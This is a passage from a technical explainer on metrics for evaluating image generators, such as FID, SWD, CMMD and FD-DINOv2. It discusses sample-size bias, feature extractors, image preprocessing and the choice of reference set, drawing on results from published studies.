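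They checked the correction on real faces and on artificial textures, splitting the images of each kind into two sets 1,000 times. For set sizes from 8 to 8,192, the average MSW stayed within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. Convolutional SWD, which had no such correction, was 4 to 9 standard deviations too high, and FID was 9 to 115 too high.

### Six Stable Diffusion sets

Haouchat and colleagues also tested how many images a metric needs to rank generated sets correctly. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one image for each of 30,000 COCO captions in 100 denoising steps, and saved the images after each of the last six steps, giving six sets that should improve slightly from one to the next. They then drew N captions at random, scored the six matching sets against the COCO photographs for those captions, and checked whether the score fell from each set to the next.

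MSW gave the correct full order in about nine out of ten draws at the smallest sample size, and in every draw with 64 or more images. CMMD and convolutional SWD matched it only at larger sizes. FID gave the correct order in fewer than half the draws at every size, and in none at the largest.

FID's order was also wrong on the full sets, where it fell from 15.8 to 12.5 and then rose to 13.4, so sample size doesn't explain all of its failure. Separately, on random subsets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 images, bias raised FID to 494%, 300% and 177% of its value on the full sets, while MSW and CMMD stayed within 2% of theirs.

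MSW may need more than 64 images in other comparisons. The six sets here contain the same pictures at successive steps, so much of the random variation cancels out when they are compared. This would not happen with two unrelated generators. Also, nobody rated the pictures, so the "correct" order assumes that every extra step improves them.

### A small collection of woodblock prints

Collections of art or craft often contain far fewer images than these tests. Yang, Wei and Xian (2025), in *Innovating China's Intangible Cultural Heritage with DeepSeek + MidJourney*, generated four portfolios in the style of Yangliuqing New Year prints, a traditional Chinese form of woodblock printing with hand-painting. They compared each portfolio with original prints by FID:

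| Portfolio | Mean FID | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: text prompt only | 245.2 | 15.3 | 220.18–267.44 |
| 2: prompt and original prints | 161.5 | 5.1 | 153.88–168.91 |
| 3: themed images and original prints | 194.4 | 5.8 | Not given in full |
| 4: all of these combined | 150.2 | 4.9 | 141.88–157.78 |

The paper doesn't give the number of original prints used or the number of images in each portfolio, and it includes no score for original prints against other original prints. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 150.2 is bias. It could be a large part, since 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against real ones. But a collection in a single style should vary less than ImageNet, so its bias may be smaller.

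The ranges are also hard to interpret. FID gives one number for a pair of sets, and the paper doesn't explain what was repeated to get a mean and a range. Yang, Wei and Xian treat the range as a measure of how consistent the individual images are, and a score above 200 as a sign of visible faults, but neither interpretation follows from the way FID works. If they scored each image separately, each generated "set" would contain one image and have no variance, so the whole variance of the original prints would be added to every score.

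The ranking may still be partly right. Portfolio 1 is 95 points behind Portfolio 4, which would be a lot to attribute to bias if the portfolios were similar in size. Portfolios 2 and 4 are only 11.3 points apart and their ranges overlap, so a difference in the number of images could explain that gap.

### What to report

The first thing to report is the number of images in each set, because both sets contribute bias. If the reference statistics are precomputed, the report should also give the number of images used to compute them.

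The simplest way to get a real-real baseline is to replace the generated set with the same number of real images that are not in the reference set, and run the same code. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of generated tissue images, uses matching set sizes for its real-real and generated-real comparisons because the number of images affects the score. Someone with 200 woodblock prints could split them at random into two halves and score one against the other, then score 100 generated images against either half. Subtracting the baseline from the model's score gives only a rough correction, because the score's bias at that set size may differ between generated images and real prints.

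Chong and Forsyth measured the noise by scoring several generators 50 times each, with a fresh set of 50,000 images each time. The standard deviations were between 0.04 and 0.06, so a gap of less than about 0.15 between two single scores could easily be chance. The repeats used the same trained models, so they don't include the variation from training a model again, which also has to be measured to support a claim about a training method. Drawing repeatedly from one fixed pool of images, with replacement, takes less computation than generating new ones, but it puts duplicates in each set and so tends to raise FID further.

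An interval around FID reflects noise but doesn't correct the bias, so it is useful mainly when compared with the baseline's interval. A permutation test, which Hao Chen uses to calibrate a new metric called ZID, makes that comparison more formal. The test pools the real and generated images, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the score. If none of 99 random splits scores as high as the original split, the p-value is 1/100. The bias can't cause a false positive, because every split has the same set sizes.

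A complete entry for the 200 prints might read: "FID 92, range 88 to 97 over 20 draws of 100 generated images against 100 prints; 100 prints against the other 100, 61 to 68 over 20 random splits." These numbers are invented, but a reader given all of them could see that the generated images differ from the prints more than two halves of the collection differ from each other.

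## The feature extractor and image preparation

Two teams could score the same 100 generated images against the same 100 prints and report different FIDs if they used different versions of the Inception network or resized the files with different software.

A Fréchet distance compares feature vectors, so it can't measure anything the extractor leaves out. The toy extractor for the beach images returned only brightness and blueness. It would give a beach and a blue-grey carpet the same vector if they were equally bright and blue, so a generator that made only carpets could get a perfect score.

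The extractor also determines how much each difference affects the score. FID squares the differences, so if an extractor scaled one feature up tenfold, an error in that feature would add a hundred times as much to the score. Scores from different extractors are therefore not on a common scale. When Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's validation photographs with its training photographs, the Fréchet distance was 0.04 with one extractor and 56.87 with another.

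### ImageNet classes in FID

Inception-v3's final layer turns its 2,048 features into scores for the ImageNet classes by taking weighted sums. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested how far FID depends on those classes. Most of their examples come from the GAN StyleGAN2, trained on a collection of face photographs called FFHQ.

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" mapped which parts of a picture affect FID. It computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced the regions of the new image to which FID was most sensitive. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and in the face pictures these regions were mostly outside the face. They matched where the object named by the network's top label would be, such as a "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". Adding noise to these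 regions raised FID more than adding it to the rest of the picture, which supports the maps. ImageNet has several classes for cats, and in cat pictures the regions were on the animal much more often.

The next experiments lowered FID without changing the generator. For example, the network might label 3% of the real photographs "seat belt" but only 2% of the generated ones. One can then draw more generated images and choose a set in which 3% have that label, matching every other class in the same way. This matching lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

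A stronger version started with 250,000 generated images and gave each one a weight. A program adjusted the weights to make FID as low as possible, then drew 50,000 images with those weights as probabilities. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the result with four extractors:

| Extractor used for the Fréchet distance | Random face images | Selected face images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (FID) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
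| ResNet-50, also trained on ImageNet labels | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV, trained without labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The selected faces looked much like the random ones, even though FID fell by two-thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough. Realistic faces and obvious faults were about equally common among the images with the highest weights and those with the lowest, so the selection had not simply removed the bad images. KID, which applies a different formula to the same features, fell by 87.5%.

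This experiment shows how far FID can fall for the wrong reason, but not how often that happens, since developers don't normally select their images this way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore examined a case from ordinary research, Projected FastGAN, a GAN that uses features learned from ImageNet to judge images during training. It had about the same FID as StyleGAN2 and similar variety, but produced more distorted faces. Its CLIP-based distance was clearly worse, which agrees with an earlier preference study by the model's developers. Training with ImageNet features probably led the generator to reproduce the details that FID measures.

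The same paper still describes FID as dependable for detecting failed training, following the progress of a single run, and comparing settings of one model. This view rests partly on private communication with people who had trained more than 10,000 generators, whose experience is useful but isn't experimental evidence.

### Human judgments and DINOv2

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues collected human judgments on a much larger scale. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses to images from 41 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, LSUN bedrooms or FFHQ faces. In each trial, a participant saw one image and said whether it was real or generated. The share of wrong answers about a generator's images measures how realistic they look.

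People mistook diffusion models' images for real ones most often on every dataset except the faces, where diffusion models and GANs were level. FID still often ranked GANs ahead of diffusion models. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common metrics computed on Inception features correlated strongly with people's error rate.

FID also rewards variety, while the error rate doesn't, so the diffusion models might have scored worse on FID because their images were less varied. Stein and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by measuring the variety within each class. Most diffusion models matched the variety of the training photographs more closely than GigaGAN did, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. A lack of variety therefore can't explain the diffusion models' worse FIDs.

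They then kept the Fréchet formula and replaced the extractor. With DINOv2, the network trained without captions or labels, the distance agreed much better with people's judgments. A large version of CLIP also did well, as did MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXt, a newer network trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, had much the same blind spots as Inception, so a bigger classifier alone probably won't fix the problem. For any one extractor, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically, which suggests that the choice of features matters more than which of these two formulas is used.

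Stein and colleagues recommend the DINOv2-based Fréchet distance, usually written FD-DINOv2, as a complete replacement for FID. Their maps of the image regions that most affect the score give a possible reason for its success. The DINOv2 score depended on the main objects and the rest of the scene, while the CLIP score depended mostly on a few objects, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture.

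The evidence for FD-DINOv2 is good but narrower than the study's size suggests. Each dataset had only 8 to 13 generators, and correlations of 0.5 or higher counted as strong. Participants judged photographic realism, so the results don't establish that DINOv2 suits watercolours or woodblock prints. FD-DINOv2 also gives more weight to realism than to variety. One diffusion model still scored very well when run with a setting that made its pictures visibly more alike within each class.

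### CMMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the extractor and the formula. They objected that Inception represents the varied output of text-to-image models poorly, that its features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, and that FID needs too many images. Their alternative, CMMD, applies the maximum mean discrepancy to CLIP features. With x and x′ as feature vectors of real images and y and y′ as those of generated ones,

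$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],\qquad k(x,y)=e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The function k measures the similarity between two vectors. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. CMMD combines the average similarities as KID does, so it is also unbiased.

Suppose there is one feature, two real images have the values 0 and 1, two generated images have 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity within each set is 0.61. The four pairs across the sets are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, and their average similarity is 0.22. The squared distance is therefore 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.22, or about 0.77 using unrounded similarities. If σ were 0.1, all these similarities would be practically zero, and so would the distance, even though the sets don't overlap. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*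 raises this objection to CMMD, which can need many more images to detect a difference when the width is poorly chosen.

Jayasumana and colleagues report that FID contradicted human raters. They also found that it did not reflect how badly images were distorted, or how images gradually improved as a text-to-image model refined them in steps. Haouchat and colleagues independently saw this last problem when they tested six stages of Stable Diffusion and FID rose again towards the end.

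However, FID can also rise during the last steps because the images really have moved away from the reference set, as with the simpler scenes in Lee and Kim's experiment. FID also reliably detected heavy damage in its original tests. The failures are serious for anyone comparing small improvements, but FID can still help detect large faults.

Later papers have adopted these metrics mostly as additions to FID. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025), a method for faster diffusion sampling, reports CMMD beside FID. *CADMA* (2026) points out that CMMD, like FID, combines realism and variety in one number, so neither score shows which of the two improved. *TRIG* (2026) observes that most studies of these metrics' reliability criticize the Inception features, not the way the metric compares them. CMMD changes both the features and the comparison, so a disagreement with FID doesn't by itself show which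 change caused it.

New extractors also leave things out. *M3-Score* rejects CLIP for radiology because CLIP learned from everyday images. The code-distribution paper objects more broadly that CLIP, DINOv2 and Inception all compress an image into one vector and lose much of its layout. It proposes a network trained to reconstruct images, which describes each one with 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. The metric then compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, appears in the two sets. This approach is promising for comparing style, because a network trained to reconstruct images has less freedom to discard texture than one trained only to label them.

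### Training a generator on the score

If a feature extractor defines what counts as an improvement, training a generator directly on the score should reveal what the extractor misses. Yang and colleagues tried this in 2026. The Fréchet formula is differentiable, so a program can calculate how to adjust the generator to lower the score. But a reliable score needs tens of thousands of images, and calculating the adjustment through all of them at every step would take far too much computation. Using a single batch of 1,024 images made their generator worse, raising FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

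Their solution, FD-loss, estimates the statistics from many batches but calculates the adjustment from only the newest one:

1. Generate a batch of images and extract their features.
2. Update a running mean, $\mu_t=\beta\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\mu_{\text{batch}}$, and a running average M of the products of features in the same way. With β = 0.999, each new batch supplies 0.1% of the average.
3. Calculate the covariance as $\Sigma_t=M_t-\mu_t\mu_t^\top$, and compute the Fréchet distance from the stored statistics of the real images.
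4. Adjust the generator to lower the distance, treating everything from earlier batches as fixed.

They applied this to pMF-B, a small ImageNet generator that makes an image in a single pass, and trained separate copies with different extractors. To compare the results across extractors, they divided each generator's distance by the distance of real validation photographs. With G for the generated images, V for the validation photographs, T for the training photographs and φ for the extractor,

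$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi(G)=\frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(G,T)}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(V,T)}.$$

For each extractor, a generator's score is its distance from the training set divided by the validation photographs' distance from the training set. The validation photographs therefore score exactly 1, and a generator twice as far away scores 2. FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP2. CLIP and SigLIP2 were both trained on images and text.

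| Extractor used in training | FID | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE together | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on SigLIP2 features more than doubled FID, yet gave the best FDr⁶ of any single extractor. Yang and colleagues also judged the resulting images to have better object structure than those from the model trained on Inception features. They conclude that FID can rank models incorrectly by visual quality.

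The FDr⁶ scores support this less strongly than they seem to. SigLIP2 is one of the six extractors, and the drop in its ratio from 31.03 to 3.61 accounts for 58% of the SigLIP2-trained model's improvement. If we leave out SigLIP2 and Inception-v3, the remaining four ratios average 6.7 for the SigLIP2-trained model and 9.6 for the Inception-trained one. Most of that gap comes from CLIP, the extractor most like SigLIP2. Without CLIP, the averages are nearly equal, at 5.4 and 5.8.

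Other results from the same paper are stronger evidence against relying on FID alone. JiT-B normally needs 50 steps to make an image. Training it on Inception features to work in one step lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised FDr⁶ from 15.65 to 22.48. Two existing generators, Drift-L and MAR-H, have nearly equal FIDs of 1.53 and 1.56, but their FDr⁶ scores are 10.92 and 5.61.

The paper also includes a human study with 2,929 votes from 17 people. Each voter saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. In all three generator families, people preferred the models trained with FD-loss to the models they started from. All the trained models in this study used the combination of SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE, so nobody voted on the most disputed comparison, between the model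 trained on SigLIP2 alone and the one trained on Inception alone.

In the other half of the study, people compared generated images with real validation photographs and preferred the photographs more often. This was true even for the strongest generator, whose FID of 0.77 was less than half the photographs' 1.68. That generator had been trained directly to match the means and covariances of the training photographs, whereas the validation photographs are just another sample. An FID below 1.68 therefore doesn't show that images look more real than photographs. FDr⁶ correctly ranked the photographs ahead of this generator, with scores of 1 and 1.89 respectively.

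Yang and colleagues don't present FDr⁶ as a replacement for human judges. The metric still compares only means and covariances, and its value depends on which six extractors are averaged. Extractors with large ratios, such as SigLIP2 and CLIP, influence it most. Any fixed set of features can become a poor measure of image quality once developers optimize for it hard enough.

### Resizing, compression and network weights

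Differences can also arise before an image reaches the extractor. A picture of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, should turn grey when shrunk to half its width. If the software keeps only every second column, the picture becomes all black or all white. Good software prevents this error, called *aliasing*, by averaging over a wider area the more it shrinks the image.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the usual FID programs did not adapt their resizing filter to the amount of shrinking. When a picture shrinks from 1,024 pixels wide to the 299 that Inception requires, each new pixel covers about 12 old ones, but the standard method blended only four. The table gives FIDs against face photographs resized with a filter that does adapt. The middle column compares those photographs with the same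 photographs resized another way.

| Resizing of the second set | The same photographs | StyleGAN2 images |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic filter, adapts (same as the reference) | 0 | 2.98 |
| Bilinear filter, adapts | 0.64 | 4.03 |
| TensorFlow bilinear filter, fixed width | 4.34 | 7.45 |
| PyTorch bilinear filter, fixed width | 4.36 | 7.45 |
| No filter | 7.43 | 10.67 |

A mismatch in resizing can add more to FID than the difference between StyleGAN2's images and real photographs does. This mismatch can easily occur when someone downloads precomputed reference statistics and resizes the generated images with different software.

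Resizing both sets with the same method removes the mismatch, but the choice of method still affects the score. StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 with the adaptive bicubic filter applied to both sets and 2.68 with no filter on either. The same change lowered the score on a collection of painted faces from 65.32 to 55.09. The worst resizing gave the lowest scores, probably because it destroyed details that would have distinguished the two sets. In some of the comparisons by Parmar and colleagues, changing the filter also changed which model or stage of training scored best.

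Compression can have an even larger effect. At 256 pixels, photographs saved as JPEG files at quality 75, the default in a common image library, had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although the two versions looked the same. The effect was smaller at 512 pixels, where later resizing removed more of the compression artifacts.

Compressing generated images can also improve their FID. The LSUN church photographs were already JPEG files, and a StyleGAN2 trained on them only partly reproduced the compression artifacts. Saving its output as JPEG files at quality 87 lowered FID from 4.00 to 3.48 without any change to the model. Researchers often report gains of that size as progress.

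FID also depends on the version of the Inception network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 for a StyleGAN2 face generator with the official TensorFlow weights, and 3.69 for the same generator with PyTorch's own Inception-v3. Each score varied by only about 0.05 over ten repeats, too little for chance to explain the gap.

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, a program that uses the adaptive bicubic filter and supplies matching reference statistics. Scores computed with clean-fid can be compared with each other, but not with scores from older programs.

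### Preparation choices for SWD

Patch SWD needs no feature extractor, but someone still has to decide which numbers describe a patch. Resolution determines what a patch contains. Seven pixels can span part of an eye in a face 128 pixels wide, but only a few eyelashes in one 1,024 pixels wide. Both sets need the same true resolution. If someone enlarges 64-pixel generated images to 128 pixels to match the photographs, the generated set will have almost no detail at the finest level of the pyramid, and the score at that level will be poor however good the images were at their original size.

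Parmar and colleagues note that resizing and compression affect any metric computed from the processed images. JPEG compression mainly removes fine detail and colour detail, so its effect on patch SWD should be strongest at the finest levels. They didn't measure this effect, and its size can't be inferred from the effect on FID.

Colour space matters because SWD depends on scale. Stretching a colour axis makes differences along it count for more, but rotating the axes leaves the exact SWD unchanged because random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Suppose lightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 in the patches and the red–green axis has one of 0.05. If a program divides each channel by its own standard deviation, an error of 0.05 becomes 0.2 in lightness but 1 in red–green. In a squared distance, the red–green error then counts 25 times as much as the lightness error.

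Patch SWD hides a uniform tint because Karras and colleagues normalize each set by its own statistics. Normalizing both sets by the photographs' statistics would keep the tint visible. If the red channel averages 0.5 in the photographs and 0.6 in the generated images, and the photographs' standard deviation is 0.25, the normalized averages would be 0 and 0.4. Someone comparing palettes would need the photographs' statistics, while someone comparing brushwork regardless of tint might prefer to normalize each set separately.

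When SWD runs on network features, as in a test by Bischoff and colleagues with 2,048 features from ImageNet pictures, it has the extractor's limitations too, because SWD's sorting step can't restore information the extractor has discarded.

### The case for keeping a fixed extractor

There is still a good argument for reporting FID on the old Inception features. Researchers can compare a new generator with one from 2018 only if both were scored on the same features. If every team chose its own extractor, old results would lose much of their use, and a team could pick the extractor that favoured its model. The choice of features can change the ranking, as in the table of FD-loss results, where the model trained on Inception features and the one trained on SigLIP2 features swap places depending on whether they are compared by FID or FDr⁶.

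Sharing a feature extractor makes FID scores comparable only if the weights, resizing, file format and number of images also match, and in practice they have not always matched. To compare existing generators, Yang and colleagues generated new images from each model and scored them all with the same program. They warn that their results may differ from the published ones. Rescoring new images takes more work than copying numbers from old papers, but it is the only way to get comparable scores.

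Even perfectly consistent FID scores can rank the worse model higher. The evidence supports using FID to compare versions of one generator, particularly if its training didn't involve ImageNet features. The evidence is much weaker for comparing different designs, where Projected FastGAN and the diffusion models in the study by Stein and colleagues had FIDs that conflicted with human judgment.

For those comparisons, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend checking any improvement in FID with an extractor that was not trained on ImageNet classes. The second extractor should also have had no part in building the generator. For example, the sampling method in *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) had the lowest FD-DINOv2 in all nine test settings and the lowest CMMD in eight. The exception was the COCO caption test with SeFi-Image, a generator that works in a space built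 on DINOv2 features. There the new method's CMMD was 0.602, worse than two other samplers at 0.559 and 0.579. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure for that generator, since an advantage on DINOv2 features could come partly from the generator's own design.

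## The choice of reference set

FID and SWD measure distance from a reference set, so a low score means that the generated images resemble that set, including its faults. If all the reference photographs are slightly blurred, a generator that reproduces the blur will score better than one that makes sharp pictures, much as JPEG compression improved the FID of StyleGAN2's church images. Depending on the reference set, images can also score worse for having qualities that people like.

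### Preferred images with a worse FID

Researchers often score text-to-image models against COCO's amateur photographs. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, took 100 COCO captions and generated a picture for each with nine settings: three models, each at three guidance scales. At every denoising step the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the guidance scale ω exaggerates the difference:

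$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}).$$

A larger ω tends to give more vivid pictures. People ranked the nine pictures for each caption, and the win rates from their rankings had a correlation of −0.900 with the win rates from FID. The settings closest to COCO by FID were mostly the ones people liked least. Kirstain and colleagues suggest that people like vivid images, which differ from COCO's photographs.

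Nine settings is a small sample, and the raters were friends and colleagues of the researchers. But *SDXL* (2023), the technical report on a later Stable Diffusion model, describes the same conflict. Users choosing among four models picked one of the two SDXL versions 85% of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1 the other 15%. Yet SDXL had the worst FID of the three generations when measured against 10,000 COCO images.

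FID can agree with human preferences, even on COCO. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compared the pool of images that people preferred with the pool they rejected. The preferred images had the lower FID for COCO captions, but for LN-COCO, a harder set of prompts, the rejected images had the lower FID in two of three comparisons between systems.

### One generator and six reference sets

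Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, kept the generator fixed and changed the reference set. For every image in six reference sets, they gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a matching prompt and generated one picture, using between 15 and 50 denoising steps. They held the guidance scale and each prompt's random seed constant. ImageReward, the network that predicts human preferences, generally gave higher scores to pictures made with more steps. With more steps, FID fell on the two sets of faces but rose on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

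They explain the difference with two properties of the reference set. *Density* measures how tightly its feature vectors cluster, based on the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour. *Effective rank* measures how many directions the set spreads over. If p_k is the share of the total spread that lies along direction k, then

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

Two directions with equal spread give an effective rank of 2. If one has 90% of the spread, the effective rank is about 1.4. The table converts Lee and Pak's densities back into typical distances, so a smaller distance means a denser set.

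| Reference set | Images | Distance to 80th neighbour | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 29,987 | 10.6 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ (faces) | 70,000 | 11.9 | 1,243 | Falls |
| COCO | 30,000 | 14.4 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 14.6 | 1,431 | Rises |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | 30,000 | 15.5 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| Flickr30K | 31,014 | 16.4 | 1,341 | Rises |

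Sets differed in how FID changed with the number of steps. Density explained 71% of this variation, and effective rank explained 66%. When ImageReward replaced the number of steps, the shares were 55% and 53%. Both properties still explained most of the variation when Lee and Pak replaced FID with KID (76% and 60%) or computed the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features (83% and 84%), so neither Inception nor the Fréchet formula can be the whole cause.

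These percentages come from only six sets. The two face sets are the densest and have the lowest effective ranks, but they also share a subject, a typical composition and automatically written captions, and any of these could be the cause. The two properties predict much less among the other four sets. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO and has a slightly higher effective rank, so its FID should have risen at least as much as COCO's, but it barely changed. The study also used only one generator, which may be better at some subjects than others.

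Lee and Pak use a simple model to show why the reference set matters. Suppose the real features have variance 1 along r of D directions and no variance along the rest, and the generator adds noise of variance λ² along every direction. For small λ, the Fréchet distance is about (D − r)λ². With λ = 0.1, noise adds 0.01 to the distance for each direction in which the real images don't vary, but only 0.000025 for each direction in which they do. The same noise therefore raises FID less when the reference set varies along more directions. But Lee and Pak acknowledge that the model can't explain why FID rose on COCO, because in the model FID always falls when the noise falls.

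They also compared FID with *precision*, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, and *recall*, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. Across the eight step counts on CelebA-HQ, precision accounted for 95% of the variation in FID and recall for 0.1%. On COCO, precision accounted for 68% and recall for 83%. FID measured against COCO may therefore depend more on the variety of the generated images than on the fidelity of each one, though eight related data points can't establish a cause.

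ImageReward is a weak proxy for quality. In a test by Kirstain and colleagues, it predicted users' choices with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for random guessing and 68.0% for human annotators. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that it favours high guidance scales even when they produce garish colours and visible faults. That bias can't explain Lee and Pak's trend, because they kept the guidance scale fixed. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several preference models also reward attractive faces, though ImageReward does so less than others. The claim that the pictures got better therefore rests largely on a weak measure, although the link between FID and the number of steps doesn't depend on ImageReward.

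### Splitting FID by direction

Lee and Kim looked for what had changed in the pictures. The squared length of each move in the transport plan behind FID is the sum of its squared lengths along perpendicular directions. If T(x) is the point to which the best plan moves x, the share of a direction w is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big].$$

The shares of 2,048 perpendicular directions add up exactly to FID. If generated beaches are too bright by 3 and not blue enough by 1, but have the correct spread, the distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Brightness accounts for 9 of this and blueness for 1. A direction along the combined error accounts for all 10. Lee and Kim's method finds the directions with the largest shares.

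The composition simplicity direction accounted for 24% of FID against COCO and about two thirds of FID's rise with more steps. It points almost exactly from the average photograph to the average generated image, and the difference between these averages makes up 85% of its share of FID. A direction built from CLIP's ranking of COCO photographs by simplicity alone accounted for 10.9% of FID and about two fifths of the rise. The largest direction in DINOv2 features also matched composition simplicity best, but less closely.

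They then repeated the analysis on the same six reference sets. More steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction each time. Along each set's largest direction, this moved the average image away from COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K, but towards the two face sets. Across the many directions with small shares, more steps reduced the distance on all six sets. On MJHQ-30K the two effects roughly cancelled, which explains the flat result that density and effective rank did not predict.

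An example with a single feature shows how the same change to a generator can raise its distance from one reference set and lower its distance from another. Suppose COCO images average 2 on a scale of simplicity and images in a face collection average 8. If extra steps move the generator's average from 5 to 6, its squared distance from the COCO average grows from 9 to 16, while its squared distance from the face average shrinks from 9 to 4.

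### Two readings of a rising FID

Lee and Kim conclude that FID is an unreliable test of quality. Engineers often accept a faster way of generating images if it doesn't raise FID, but Lee and Kim's result shows that a lower FID can come with worse images, as measured by ImageReward.

But FID may also be correctly measuring a difference from COCO that readers mistake for lower quality. Captions may contribute to this difference because they usually mention only the main objects, so a generator that follows them has no instruction to add the clutter found in COCO's photographs. Interpreting FID as a measure of difference fits its definition better, since nothing in the formula refers to quality, but this interpretation doesn't support papers that use FID against COCO as evidence of better pictures.

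If the reference set is at fault, FID should agree better with people when the set contains images they like. MJHQ-30K provides some evidence for this. *Playground v2.5* (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of Midjourney 5.2 images in ten categories, selected for being attractive and matching their prompts. Measured against it, FID was 9.55 for SDXL, 7.07 for Playground v2 and 4.48 for Playground v2.5. Playground's user studies produced the same ranking, whereas SDXL's poor score against COCO had conflicted with its popularity. The comparison has only three models, two of them from the company that assembled the reference set.

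Users in those studies also preferred Playground v2.5 to Midjourney 5.2, the source of the reference images. When people prefer a generator's images to the reference set, changes that make those images less appealing can lower the generator's FID.

### Mixed styles

When a reference set mixes styles, images that match none of them can score better than perfect images in one of them. Suppose half the set is watercolours, which average 2 on some feature, and half is ink drawings, which average 8, each with variance 1. The pooled mean is 5, and the pooled variance is 1 + 9 = 10 because it includes the gap between the two styles. A generator that makes only perfect watercolours has a Fréchet distance of (5 − 2)² + (√10 − 1)², or about 13.7. One that makes only muddy hybrids, with mean 5 and variance 1, has a distance of about 4.7, which would fall to zero if the hybrids had variance 10.

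*Consistent Distributed Ranking of Generative Models via Kernel Distances* (Wang, Farnia and colleagues, 2023) compares two real generator networks, whose outputs differed in variety, against six collections of generated faces, each fairly uniform but different from the others. Against the individual collections, the generators' FIDs averaged 195.0 and 195.4, and differed by no more than 1 on any one collection. Against the pool of all six, their FIDs were 100.5 and 190.9. FIDs for separate styles and a pooled FID therefore can't replace each other, and a mixed reference set calls for both, although the FIDs for the smaller groups will have more sampling bias.

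Kernel distances such as KID don't have this problem, because the average of the group distances exceeds the pooled distance by the same amount for every generator. Squared distances on a line follow the same rule. With groups at 2 and 8, a generator at 4 has squared distances of 4 and 16 from the groups, which average 10, and a squared distance of 1 from the centre at 5. For a generator at 7, the average is 13 and the squared distance from the centre is 4, so the difference is 9 in both cases. Because the difference is the same for every generator, Wang and colleagues could prove that averaging the group distances always ranks generators the same way as pooling the groups.

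### Skewed collections

A reference set reflects how its images were gathered. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) used two sets of photographs of everyday objects from around the world, GeoDE and DollarStreet. Residents took the GeoDE pictures, and the object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame. DollarStreet's photographers sought out poor and remote places. The same object from the same region could therefore look typical in one set and unusual in the other.

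The proportions of the reference set matter too. The part of DollarStreet that Hall and colleagues used has about 9,000 images from Asia and 2,700 from Europe. A generator scored against the whole set would do best if nearly half its images resembled those from Asia, whether or not its users wanted that. Hall and colleagues instead compared the generated images for each region with real images from that region, using separate measures of realism and variety. Generators did worse on both measures for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. A newer version of one model also ranked below an older one, even though models of this kind had improved on standard benchmarks.

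Reference sets collected from a search engine have their own skew. *Do I look like a `cat.n.01` to you?* (2025) tested whether models could illustrate dictionary concepts, using images retrieved by search as the reference. It notes that FID then measures closeness to the search results, which may not show the right concept.

### Choosing and describing a reference set

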